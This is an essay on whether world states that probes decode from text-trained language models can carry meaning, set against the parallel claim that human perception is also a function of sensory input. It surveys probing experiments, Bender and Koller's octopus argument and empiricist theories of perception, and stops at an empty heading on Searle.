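# Would the objection that language models only compute functions of their input also deny meaning to human perception?

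## World states in text-trained models and the dispute about them

A large language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Some of these models are trained only on text, yet since 2021 researchers have been able to read world states, or descriptions of how things stand in a situation, from their internal activity. One example is which of several beakers is empty after a series of pourings. Sceptics object that this activity is merely a function of the words that went in, and their opponents answer that a person's picture of the world is likewise a function of what reached the senses. Mitchell reports in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

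### Models, probes and what they leave open

Developers train a text-only model without labels or a separate description of the world. They cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), hide some of them, usually the next one, and have the network assign a probability to every candidate. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the network slightly to raise the probability of the correct token. Inside the network, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which successive layers revise using the other tokens. Once training is over, researchers can examine these vectors with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one chosen fact from them. They freeze the model, run it on texts for which they know the facts, train the probe on the resulting vectors, and test it on new texts. Andreas (2024) explains in the lecture *Language Models as World Models* that the probe has to be small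 because a powerful classifier might do the interpreting itself, whereas a linear one can do little more than translate what the vectors already hold.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the model's activity. As Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) point out in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, this doesn't establish that the model uses the information. To find out, researchers have to intervene by overwriting part of the activity and checking whether the output changes.

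Suppose a probe decodes "empty" from a model's vectors for the words "the second beaker". The content of those vectors, if they have any, is what they are about and what would make them correct or incorrect. Here they might be about the second beaker, and incorrect if it still contains liquid. Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the particular thing it picks out. Grounding is whatever connects symbols or internal states to the things they are about. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes probes of this sort as decoding propositional content, which can be true or false. He also notes that training such a probe requires knowing the true states in advance. Researchers therefore supply the labels, and much of the dispute is over whether the vectors have the labelled content independently of those labels.

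### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known argument that text alone cannot supply meaning in *Climbing towards NLU*, a year before the beaker experiments. They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Let *E* be the set of expressions and *I* the set of communicative intents, which are the things people use language to convey or bring about. Meaning is then a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use expression *e* to evoke intent *i*. They define understanding as recovering *i* from *e*.

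Conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across all uses of an expression, stands between the expression and the speaker's intent. It too must connect to something outside language, because it needs an interpretation, such as a way of testing whether a sentence is true in a model of the world. Intents can concern bank accounts or a hypothetical world, so the definition still applies if a beaker in a story is invented. Bender and Koller argue that no learner can recover the pairing of expressions with intents from a text corpus, however large, because the corpus contains only the expressions.

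Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. A and B live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages in English through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who knows no English, taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies from statistical patterns. O then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. O has never encountered rope or a coconut and can only send the kind of praise B used to give in reply to similar messages. Later, a bear chases A, who begs O to explain how to make a weapon from some sticks, and O cannot help.

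Many readers took the story as a prediction of what models would fail to do. Evidence against that prediction came within months, when the writer Gwern Branwen got reasonable-sounding advice about bears from the model GPT-3. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay from the same year, argues that this reading misses the story's purpose, which was to show what is missing from O's input. It quotes Bender to the effect that O's success or failure was never really the issue. Bender and Koller also considered whether a network's internal vectors might themselves be meanings. They rejected the idea because such vectors lack the interpretations that conventional meanings need and are not communicative intents.

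### The beaker experiment

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether text-trained models represent the state of the world that a text describes. They used BART and T5, which have 139 million and 220 million parameters and are small by present standards. Each has an encoder, which turns the whole input into vectors, and a decoder, which writes text from those vectors. The team fine-tuned (further trained) both models on two kinds of text. In the first, Alchemy, each text lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid in a fixed format, followed by human-written instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The models had to predict the next instruction. The second, TextWorld, consists of transcripts from computer-generated adventure games in which a player walks through rooms, opens chests and picks up keys.

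For Alchemy, the probe averaged the vectors of the words that gave a beaker's *initial* contents, applied one linear map, and compared the result with the model's own encodings of sentences such as "the second beaker has 3 green". The closest sentence was the probe's answer for the beaker's *final* contents. The team scored single entities (every fact about one beaker or object correct) and whole states (every fact about everything correct). They compared the results with those from networks that lacked some or all of the training and from two rules that use no network. The table shows the percentages correct. Where there are two figures, the first is for BART and the second for T5.

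| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, single beakers | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, single entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained, fine-tuned model | 75.0 / 75.5 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 95.2 / 96.9 | 48.7 / 53.8 |
| Probe on the pretrained model, no fine-tuning | 69.3 / 74.1 | 1.1 / 4.3 | 91.1 / 94.3 | 23.2 / 38.9 |
| Probe on a fine-tuned model, no pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
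| Probe on a random, untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Rule: nothing ever changes | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Rule: always guess the most frequent state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The single-beaker scores are less impressive than they look, because assuming that nothing ever changes gets 62.7 percent, only about 13 points below the probe. The difference between the model and such rules is much clearer when whole states are scored, but the best probe still fails on nearly half the TextWorld states and most of the Alchemy ones. Pretraining on general text contributed more than fine-tuning, which suggests that the models did not learn to track states only from the beaker stories.

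Li and colleagues then altered the models' vectors directly. They wrote two texts with the same opening description, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. They replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker's description with the corresponding vectors from the second text. No real text had produced this mixture, but if the vectors carry the beakers' states, it should represent two empty beakers. The next instructions T5 wrote from the mixture were compatible with that state 75.4 percent of the time, against 37.9 and 29.1 percent from the unmixed vectors. For BART the figures were 57.7 against 20.4 and 16.1 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that, in a narrow sense, training on text produces models of meaning as well as of form.

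### Corrections and confirmations, 2023 to 2026

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) made the sharpest correction. Each Alchemy instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7 percent of the final states were the same as the initial ones. Another 24.9 percent were beakers that had held liquid and ended up empty, which a word like "drain" is often enough to predict, whatever the beaker held before. Only the remaining 12.4 percent required combining the description with the instructions. The probe scored 86.8 percent on the easy cases and 3.1 percent on the hard ones. In TextWorld, giving each question its most common answer from the training data scored 88.5 percent on single entities. The intervention had a related weakness, because the pasted vectors always came from a text with a "drain" instruction and so may have carried only a trace of that word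 rather than a fuller record of the beaker.

This is damaging, but it applies only to what a *linear* probe could find. In their appendix, Li and colleagues had also trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state from the same vectors. It got 53.5 percent of whole Alchemy states right, against 0 percent with a randomly initialized network. The vectors therefore seem to contain state information that a single matrix cannot read. However, the decoder may have computed the state itself, and researchers prefer small probes because they reduce this risk.

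Kim and Schuster built a cleaner test, with objects moving among seven boxes and no instruction that reveals the answer. GPT-3, trained mainly on ordinary text, mostly repeated the initial description. Only GPT-3.5 models, whose training included a great deal of code, tracked where the objects were. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) extended the finding to openly available models. Code is text, but the result complicates any simple verdict on text-only training. Bender and Koller themselves had allowed that code containing unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its outputs, offers partial grounding to a learner able to recognize them.

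Entity tracking appears in much smaller models when the stories are more natural. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short narratives in which someone tidies a room and moves an object, such as a key from a basket to a box. They recruited 48 people and excluded from each task's analysis anyone who scored below 50 percent on it. The remaining 41 people on the naming task gave the right place 75.3 percent of the time, and the remaining 43 on the choice task picked it 79.3 percent of the time. A model with 410 million parameters matched them on the choice task, and models with about 70 billion parameters were close to perfect. Replacing the objects' names with invented words changed accuracy by no more than three points, so the models were not relying on where keys usually go. The smaller models'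 training data included some code, so it remains unclear whether code contributes to the ability. The study also measured only the models' output and did not examine their internal states.

Studies of models' internal representations suggest that the term "world state" can overstate what they contain. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) probed a 13-billion-parameter model at the last word before it had to list a box's contents. Probes for what was in that box reached nearly 90 percent accuracy, where chance is 50, but probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30, where chance is about 12. The model apparently doesn't keep track of all seven boxes as it reads. It gathers the relevant information all at once when asked about a box, and it handles removals with a fragile tag that suppresses the object's name everywhere,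 which leads to errors that the team predicted and then found. (BART and T5 differ because their encoders use later words when processing earlier ones.) Li, Guo and Andreas, who trained models on sequences of shuffles, likewise found no step-by-step simulation. Their models computed the joint effect of neighbouring shuffles and then combined the results.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) replaced a language model's activity with static word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near each other. Averages of these vectors, ignoring word order, predicted the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures fairly well (*R*² of 0.42 to 0.59), though less well than a language model's activity. He concludes that decodability alone cannot distinguish a representation of a property from word associations. The beaker results are harder to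 explain this way, because an average that ignores word order is the same for "pour the first beaker into the second" and "pour the second beaker into the first".

Andreas was asked in his lecture whether the 2021 probes might only be detecting what had already been stated about each object. He answered that this was probably true, and that the model seems to keep the most recent text about an object together with its implications. He added that these records are structured, are tied to particular words, and affect what the model writes.

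### Two beakers

In a minimal example, the first beaker has two units of green liquid, the second has one, and someone pours the second into the first. Any reader can work out that the first beaker now has three units and the second has none, without being told so or seeing any beakers. The second beaker's final state follows from the pouring alone, but the first beaker's also depends on the initial description, which makes the first beaker one of Kim and Schuster's hard cases.

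The input-function objection is that the input text and the rules of pouring already determine the answer, so a network that computes the answer has only turned one pattern of text into another. On this view, a world state decoded from the network's activity is a function of the input text and is not evidence that the activity means anything.

The parity reply is that a person watching the pouring also computes the beakers' state from the light now reaching their eyes and the effects of earlier stimulation on their brain. If being a function of past and present input ruled out meaning, human perception would have no meaning either.

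## The case for the objection

The input-function objection is a reconstruction, though published critics make similar arguments. Calling a network's state "only a function of the input text" can express three complaints. On the *information reading*, the text already determined the state, so finding it in the network shows only that the network processed the text. On the *syntax reading*, the state is more elaborate syntax that still lacks an interpretation. On the *aboutness reading*, the state varies with the world only because the text does, so it is about the text.

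### The information reading

The closest formal result comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treated probing as an estimate of mutual information, MI(*T*; *R*), which is the amount by which knowing a representation *R* reduces one's uncertainty about a property *T*. Computing on data can't add information. For any function *f* of a sentence *S*, MI(*T*; *f*(*S*)) ≤ MI(*T*; *S*), a theorem known as the data-processing inequality. BERT, the language model they studied, turns a sentence into vectors by a fixed computation, so the vectors can't hold more information about *T* than the sentence does. If no two sentences ever get the same vectors, which is a mild assumption, one could in principle run the computation backwards and recover the sentence. The two amounts are then equal:

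MI(*T*; *S*) ≥ MI(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ MI(*T*; BERT⁻¹(BERT(*S*))) = MI(*T*; *S*)

They concluded that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the representations.

Pimentel and colleagues were writing about grammar, for instance whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, but their argument also applies to the beakers. If the text determines the final contents, the vectors hold whatever information the text holds about them. This argument relies almost entirely on the vectors being a function of the input, which establishes very little. An untrained network with random weights also computes a function of the text, and if it keeps different texts apart, it holds exactly the same information about the beakers. Yet the probe in the beaker experiment recovered far more whole states from the fully trained networks than from a random one, so it must have been measuring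 something besides the amount of information.

Pimentel and colleagues call this other thing ease of extraction, and they urge researchers to define it properly. Their measurements show why it matters. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, on eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors hold at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText's, because they determine which word it is. In practice, the estimates for BERT were higher in only five of the languages, because the probes had too little data to extract all the information in the vectors.

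Experiments can test the information reading if it is stated in terms of how easily information can be extracted. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a network's input *X* as an observation of some world *W*, and its internal activity *Z* as a stage between input and output. In their definition, *Z* contains a world model if a simple function of *Z* recovers a simplified description of *W*, and the model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function recovers the same description directly from *X*. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) similarly requires non-trivial recovery of the hidden variables that generated the data.

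This condition is easier to fail than it looks. If a physical system has *n* variables and we record a single measurement of it at successive moments, then under mild conditions a window of 2*n* + 1 measurements is enough to reconstruct the system's dynamics. A network found to contain those dynamics may therefore have done no more than keep its recent inputs.

So if a simple function of the words gives the beaker's state, the objector is right that the network deserves little credit. If only a complicated function does, and the network has made the result easy to read, it deserves some credit. But the state is a function of the input in both cases, so the version of the information reading that experiments can test doesn't rely on the premise that language models only compute functions of their input.

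### The syntax reading

The syntax reading builds on Bender and Koller's claim that a network's vectors aren't meanings because they lack an interpretation. Bender and Koller granted that the vectors capture which words are similar in meaning, but called this a weak reflection of meaning itself. They also denied that "deep syntax", such as a graph of the semantic relations between the words of a sentence, is meaning, because a learner could perhaps get it from form alone.

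The verdict also applies to the beaker experiment. A decoded beaker state would be another layer of deep syntax, useful for predicting the next sentence but no more connected to a beaker than a sentence diagram is.

*What Do Language Models Model?* (Klein 2025) distinguishes two kinds of semantics. A data format such as a list has an internal semantics, which fixes what one can do to a list and what stays the same afterwards, but does not link the list to the world. An ordinary map has an additional semantics that lets its users link it to places. Klein himself holds that language models represent the world, so he does not support the syntax reading, but his distinction helps it. Suppose a network's vectors amount to a list with seven slots, and the contents of the slots change correctly with every pouring. The same list with the same changes could equally describe seven bank accounts and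 the transfers between them, so a person who knows what "beaker" means has to supply the link to beakers.

The syntax reading is true only if nothing about the model can settle how to interpret the list, including the model's training, its causal history and the way it uses the list. This is a strong claim, and the fact that the list is a function of the input is no evidence for it. A list produced by chance, without any input, would be just as uninterpreted. The parity reply is therefore largely irrelevant to this reading, because it is directed at a premise that the reading doesn't need. An opponent has to show either that something does supply the interpretation or that brain states lack one in the same way.

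### Does the probe supply the meaning?

A related worry is that the interpretation comes from the experimenters, who train the probe and supply its labels. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg even include human judgement in the definition they propose. For messy real-world data, they let the description of the world be anything a person can reasonably understand, and in practice people do the labelling. In one of their examples, a network was trained on product reviews, and a single neuron's activity tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing the neuron at one value made the network write negative text, and fixing it at another made it write positive text. The neuron therefore affects the output, but people judged the sentiment of both the reviews and the generated text.

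In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) found a way to test how much the probe contributes. They trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. The programs used five commands: move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. Each program was six to ten commands long and came after five pairs of grids, written as text, showing the grid before and after the program ran. The training text left out the states in between. Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4 percent of the time.

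While the model wrote, Jin and Rinard recorded its internal activity and trained probes to predict from it the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. The probes did fairly well, but perhaps the recorded activity contained only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probes, rather than the model, had learned to run the program. Jin and Rinard call this obvious deflationary explanation the syntactic record hypothesis.

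To find out, they changed what the commands mean. In one version, "turn right" and "turn left" swapped meanings. In a more extreme version, all five commands got new meanings, so that "turn right" meant "move" and "move" meant "turn left". They ran the same programs under the new rules, which sent the robot along different paths, and trained new probes to predict those paths from the original vectors. If the vectors held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new rules about as easily as the old ones. If the vectors held the robot's state, the new probe would have to convert one path into the other and should do worse.

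The scores below are for the state that results from the command the model is about to write. Each is the geometric mean, in percent, of the accuracies on direction, position and obstacles.

| Probe | True rules | Left and right swapped | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

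Every probe did worse under the false rules, and Jin and Rinard rejected the syntactic record hypothesis. The model also couldn't simply have been recalling states from its training text. No training program was shorter than six commands, yet the largest probe got the robot's position right 93.3 percent of the time after one command and 74.9 percent after five.

A year later, in *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) identified two problems with their own comparison. The model had seen the "after" grids, which the true rules had produced, so its vectors could match those rules better for that reason alone. The harsher version also made the marker commands turn the robot, which they had never done before, so the task may have become harder. Their earlier study already contained some evidence of the first problem. When they blanked out the "after" grids, the gap for the left-right swap,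 which had been 1.7 to 5.9 points, fell to 0.4 points or less. The gap for the harsher version stayed between 7.0 and 12.5 points, but the second problem applies to that version.

The corrected test used random programs, replaced the "after" grid with a copy of the "before" grid, and shuffled only the three commands that move or turn the robot, which makes the true and false rules equally hard. All three probes were still more accurate with the true rules. For states at depths that the model had seen as end results in training, the difference was about 12 points with one hidden layer and 15 with two. For other depths it was only about 4 and 7 points, although the raw accuracies were higher (52 and 58 percent, against 48 and 51). A probe's raw accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how much of the computation the model has done.

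Swapping only left and right gave a gap of about zero. Jin and Rinard attribute this to the two tasks being similar, since the swap mostly reflects the robot's path. They also point out that one positive result with a fair comparison is enough. That seems logically right to me, but it leaves open whether these vectors distinguish the true path from its mirror image.

This partly answers the worry about the experimenters. In this setting the interpretation doesn't come entirely from the probe, and the researchers' labels aren't arbitrary, because rival labels of equal difficulty fit the vectors less well. How far this weakens the syntax reading depends on what counts as an interpretation. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a program as a function from its inputs to its outputs, and by that definition the model learned part of what Karel programs mean. Their concession about unit tests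 covered only a learner whose developer had equipped it to interpret them, which wasn't true of this model. A defender of the syntax reading can still reply that the grids were text too, since a corpus can contain a program's outputs but not physical objects such as beakers.

### What the aboutness reading still needs

Suppose someone writes that the second beaker is empty when it is full. A text-only model's vectors will match the report. Emptying the beaker without changing the report would leave the vectors the same, whereas changing the report would change them even if the beaker stayed full. Once the text is fixed, the beaker makes no further difference. The aboutness reading adds to this fact the principle that a state is about the nearest thing that determines it in this way. The fact follows from the model computing a function of its input, but the principle doesn't.

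A system with a camera also computes only a function of its input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use the same diagram for a text model and a robot vacuum cleaner. The world reaches the text model through people writing reviews, and it reaches the robot through a camera photographing a living room. If the image stays the same, moving a chair doesn't change the robot's internal floor plan. If computing only a function of its input means that a text model's states are only about text, then the robot's floor plan is only about pixels, and human vision is only about light on the retina.

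To avoid denying meaning to perception too, a defender of the objection has to add a premise that is true of text, false of the senses and relevant to content. Pointing out that the input consists of words isn't enough, because someone who learns from a letter that a beaker is empty has a belief about the beaker, even though the beaker affected them only through the letter. The defender can answer that this person has dealt with physical things before, but then the premise concerns the person's whole history and not the current input. The relevant parts of that history might include direct causal contact, action and the body.

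Another candidate is biological or learned function. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, most naturalistic theories hold that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. These conditions alone leave no room for error. If flies and occasionally bees set off a state in a frog's brain, the state might just be correctly registering "fly or bee". Such theories therefore also require that the state have the *function* of detecting flies, because selection or learning favoured it for that, so that responding to a bee counts as a mistake. A text-only model arguably meets the information condition indirectly, since people's dealings with the world shaped its corpus, and interventions can test whether the model uses that information. The function condition is harder to meet, because next-word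 prediction favours whatever helps to predict words. Citing Butlin (2021), Millière and Buckner say that on the face of it this is the wrong kind of training to give a state the function of tracking anything outside language.

This gives the defender a much better argument. Training selected the model's states for predicting text, whereas evolution and learning selected perceptual states for dealing with things such as flies. But the argument now depends on how the states were selected rather than on whether they are functions of their input. Millière and Buckner also warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else. A state might help to predict words because it tracks what the words describe. They also report a reply by Mollo and Millière (2025), who argue that later training on human preferences can give a model's states functions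 that involve the world. If they are right, the repaired objection would still apply to the models in the beaker experiment, which had no such training, but not necessarily to the chatbots that most people use.

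## The case for parity with human perception

The parity reply is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a principle by deriving something unacceptable from it. In full, it runs:

1. When a text-only model processes a story about a beaker, the state that a probe decodes is a function of the model's input.
2. If a state is only a function of a system's input, it is not about anything beyond that input.
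3. When a person looks at a beaker, their perceptual state is also only a function of input, namely the past and present stimulation of their senses.
4. From 2 and 3, the person's perceptual state is not about the beaker.
5. But it is about the beaker. Someone who seems to see liquid in an empty beaker has made a mistake about the beaker, not about the light.
6. So premise 2 is false, and premise 1 by itself gives no reason to deny that the model's state is about a beaker.

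### Ways of resisting the argument

Almost nobody disputes premise 1. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, but only after computing the vectors that the probe reads. Even if the randomness came earlier, it would not help connect those vectors with a beaker.

Most critics of language models would probably replace premise 2 with a narrower condition, such as causal contact with what the input describes or the ability to change the input by acting. The objection would then depend entirely on the new condition, as with the argument from biological function.

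Naive realists reject premise 3. They hold that seeing a beaker is a relation between a person and a beaker, and that the beaker is part of that relation. Someone who hallucinates a beaker could have the same retinal stimulation and brain activity as someone who sees one, without standing in that relation, so the input doesn't determine the perceptual state. This blocks the reductio, but the activity in the person's visual cortex is still a function of the input. Naive realists must either deny that this activity has any content or allow that a function of the input can have some. They also need a separate account of the person who learns from a letter that a beaker is empty, because that person isn't perceiving a beaker.

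One could even deny premise 5, at least as a claim about some deep fact. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating "understanding" as a term we apply to a system when its behaviour becomes too complex to explain conveniently in any other way. If that is all understanding is, people and models are on a par after all, but the parity matters less.

The most careful objector never asserted premise 2. The input-function objection is that a decoded state is no *evidence* of meaning, which is weaker than saying the state has none. Neuroscientists can also decode what a person is looking at from activity in the visual cortex, and this objector can say that those results are no evidence of meaning either. We credit people with perception on other grounds, such as what they do and what our own experience is like. This position is consistent, and the reductio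 doesn't refute it. But it implies that decoding isn't evidence of content in any system, so the objection is no longer specific to language models.

### Perception from behind the senses

Premise 3 has a long history, mostly among empiricists. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that all our simple ideas derive from simple impressions, such as a sensation of red. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, lists this doctrine among the classic statements suggesting that thinking requires sensing, which is what critics of text-only models believe. But Hume's view of the impressions themselves helps the parity reply. He thought reason could not discover their ultimate cause, because the mind never has anything before it except its own perceptions and so can't compare them with objects.

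The physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz gave this idea a scientific form in the 1860s. If you close an eye and press on its outer corner, you see a patch of light on the side towards your nose. Light that reaches the outer part of the retina normally comes from that side, so the visual system locates the patch there even though pressure caused it. Helmholtz called such processes unconscious inferences. He concluded that sensations are signs of objects, not copies. A sign doesn't have to resemble its object. It only has to recur when the same object acts on us under the same conditions, and we have to learn to read it. That description fits words about as well as it fits sensations, although Helmholtz thought we learn to read our sensations largely by moving around.

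W. V. Quine's version sounds even more like an account of a language model. In *Word and Object* (1960), he traced our knowledge of the world to irritations of the body's surfaces. In "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969), he described a human subject who receives certain patterns of light and eventually produces a description of a three-dimensional world and its history. The output goes far beyond the input, and Quine thought psychology should explain how. He did not infer that the description was about the patterns of light rather than the world.

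Heinz von Foerster, a founder of cybernetics, pointed out in the 1970s that a nerve cell's response encodes how strong the stimulation was at that point on the body, but not the physical nature of its cause. A fibre from the eye and a fibre from the ear carry the same kind of electrical pulse. It matters which fibre is active, and the brain's wiring preserves that distinction, but the wiring only determines where a pulse goes next and does not specify that pulses on a particular fibre mean light.

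Choe (2019), in *Meaning vs. Information, Prediction vs. Memory, and Question vs. Answer*, turns this into something very close to the reductio. Imagine sitting in a dark room with four light bulbs that blink from time to time. They seem to stand for something, but you couldn't work out what from inside the room. Now let the room be the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing in the brain. The bulbs are neurons that respond to lines at four different angles, and the later visual areas take your place. By the same reasoning, those areas couldn't understand what the neurons' activity means, and we should all be blind. Choe calls this absurd. His solution is to let the person in the room steer the camera that drives the bulbs, so he doesn't conclude that text is enough for a model.

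The philosopher Jakob Hohwy holds the most explicit modern version of the view. In *The Predictive Mind* (2013) he describes the brain as constantly predicting its sensory input and revising its model of the hidden causes when the predictions fail. In later work he argues that this puts the brain behind a boundary, where its only evidence about the outside world is the states of the senses. If he is right, premise 3 needs little further defence. A system can predict its input well without representing what causes it, so the fact that language models also learn by predicting their input does not show that they represent its causes.

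Not everyone in this tradition supports the rest of the argument. Von Foerster took his point about nerves to suggest that we construct the reality we perceive, and Hume's view leads to doubts about whether we can know anything about external objects. The parity reply needs the tradition's more optimistic view that signals that look nothing like a beaker can still lead someone to a state that is about one.

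### How much information gets through

Let *W* be some fact about the world, *X* a system's input and *S* a state that the system computes from *X*. Once we know *X*, learning *S* tells us nothing new about *W*, so MI(*W*; *S* | *X*) = 0. There are two ways of splitting up what *X* and *S* jointly reveal about *W*, and they must give the same total:

MI(*W*; *X*) + MI(*W*; *S* | *X*) = MI(*W*; *S*) + MI(*W*; *X* | *S*)

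The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, so MI(*W*; *S*) ≤ MI(*W*; *X*). Pimentel and colleagues applied this same data-processing inequality to sentences and vectors, but here it starts one step earlier, with the world. The derivation doesn't depend on what kind of thing *X* is, so *X* could be a paragraph or the firing of every cell in the optic nerve.

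A coin toss shows how the bound works. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty. If a signal gives the wrong answer with probability *p*, whether the coin landed heads or tails, it carries 1 − *H*(*p*) bits about the coin, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). A written report that is right 90 percent of the time carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, and a sensor that is right 99 percent of the time carries 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits. No processing of the report or the sensor's reading can yield more information about the coin than that signal carries.

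More text can also close the gap. Four such reports with independent errors jointly carry about 0.92 bits, as much as the sensor. Real reports are rarely independent, because people copy one another's mistakes, so four of them usually carry less. If nobody writes down a fact or anything that depends on it, even a million reports carry no information about it.

There are good reasons to expect large losses of this kind. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the senses deliver rich, high-dimensional streams, while text holds only indices, discrete labels that people can share because they are much simpler than what they label. A system that can't match the labels to its own perceptions loses whatever the labels left out. But the senses also discard a great deal. For example, physically different mixtures of light look identical to us if they excite each of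 the eye's three types of colour receptor by the same amount.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, devised a thought experiment to separate richness of data from access to the world. Scientists fit millions of newborns with an implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything they sense and every movement they make throughout their lives. A neural network then trains on the recordings by predicting the next few seconds from what came before. Its data include sights, sounds and movements as well as words. But it has only records of other people's encounters with objects such as beakers, so it has had no more contact with a beaker than a text-only model has. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensory recordings and text differ in degree, by how much information about the world they contain. They admit that it is hard to resist feeling that the recordings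 are closer to the world.

A critic could reply that the network's states are meaningless too. That is a fair answer, but it means that sensory data alone wouldn't give text-only models meaning. The critic must therefore think meaning also requires something that the people had while the implants were recording and the network never had.

The coin example also shows why the bound can't settle the question either way. A witness who is wrong 90 percent of the time provides as much information as one who is right 90 percent of the time, because a listener who knows this can reverse every report. Mutual information doesn't capture the difference between the two witnesses, yet content is what would make a report correct or incorrect. So the bound rules out the idea that people differ from models because people's states contain more than their input does, but it doesn't explain what gives either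 of them content.

### Who makes the reply about language models

Several philosophers have made different arguments of this type about language models. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that the "stochastic parrots" objection overgeneralises. According to this objection, language models are trained only to predict words, so they only reproduce statistical patterns. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that human cognition also involves a great deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning, and nobody takes this to show that people don't understand anything.

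This parity concerns how a system *learns*, whereas the parity reply concerns what its states are functions *of*. One can accept that people learn statistically and still think that they learn from something better than words. Goldstein and Levinstein make some points about causal chains in response to the complaint that models lack senses, but their main answer is that a capable enough system could form hypotheses about whatever produces its text, as scientists do about things too small to see. They don't argue that the complaint overgeneralises. They cite Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on sequences generated by a hidden process and found that the networks' internal activity took on the geometry that theory predicts for an ideal observer's beliefs about that process. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the complaint might matter little even if it succeeds, since many current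 models also take images.

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, come closer to the parity reply. They argue that humans have no "immaculate" direct access to the world either. They question whether the octopus's access to the islands differs in kind from our access to viruses or quarks, which we know mostly through numbers and graphs on a screen. They rely on the philosopher Alexander Bird's account of evidence, in which any knowledge counts as evidence if someone uses it to gain more knowledge. Newton, for example, could use Kepler's laws of planetary motion as evidence without repeating the observations behind them.

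The comparison is good but incomplete. A physicist who reads a number off a screen interprets it using a language and a lifetime of seeing and handling things, whereas the octopus begins with neither. The quark example shows that knowledge can go far beyond perception, but not that it can start without any. Gomes and Shyam say that rebutting the critics' slogans does not establish what current AI can do, though they also argue separately that models have some knowledge.

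Chalmers mainly discusses parity between text and camera input. He considers the argument that language models don't think because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. One possible answer is that a model's text input is itself a kind of sense. A multimodal model receives an image as a sequence of binary numbers, and a text-only model receives a written version of the same image in the same form. The difference between the two files is fairly trivial, so it is unclear why it should decide whether a system has sensory representations. Chalmers lists three possibilities: neither model has them, both do, or only the multimodal model does because images play a different role in it. He tentatively favors the view that both can have them. He also notes that human brains process images and language in completely different ways, a difference that defenders of parity shouldn't ignore.

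*The Singleton Fallacy* goes further, and I think too far. It argues that adding images or sounds only gives a model more structure to learn, which is a reasonable point about training. But it also claims that asking for anything beyond such structure leads to dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world. Someone who thinks that content depends on causal history or biological function is asking for more than structure, but both of those are physical.

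The comparison with people can also count against models. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) likens a text model to a deaf, mute, blind and disembodied human with words encoded directly into the brain. Everything that reaches a brain is encoded, including what comes along the optic nerve, so the encoding doesn't make this person unusual. They are unusual because they receive very little and can't act on any of it, and an objector who finds the picture persuasive should base the objection on those limits.

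### Searle's answer to the robot reply

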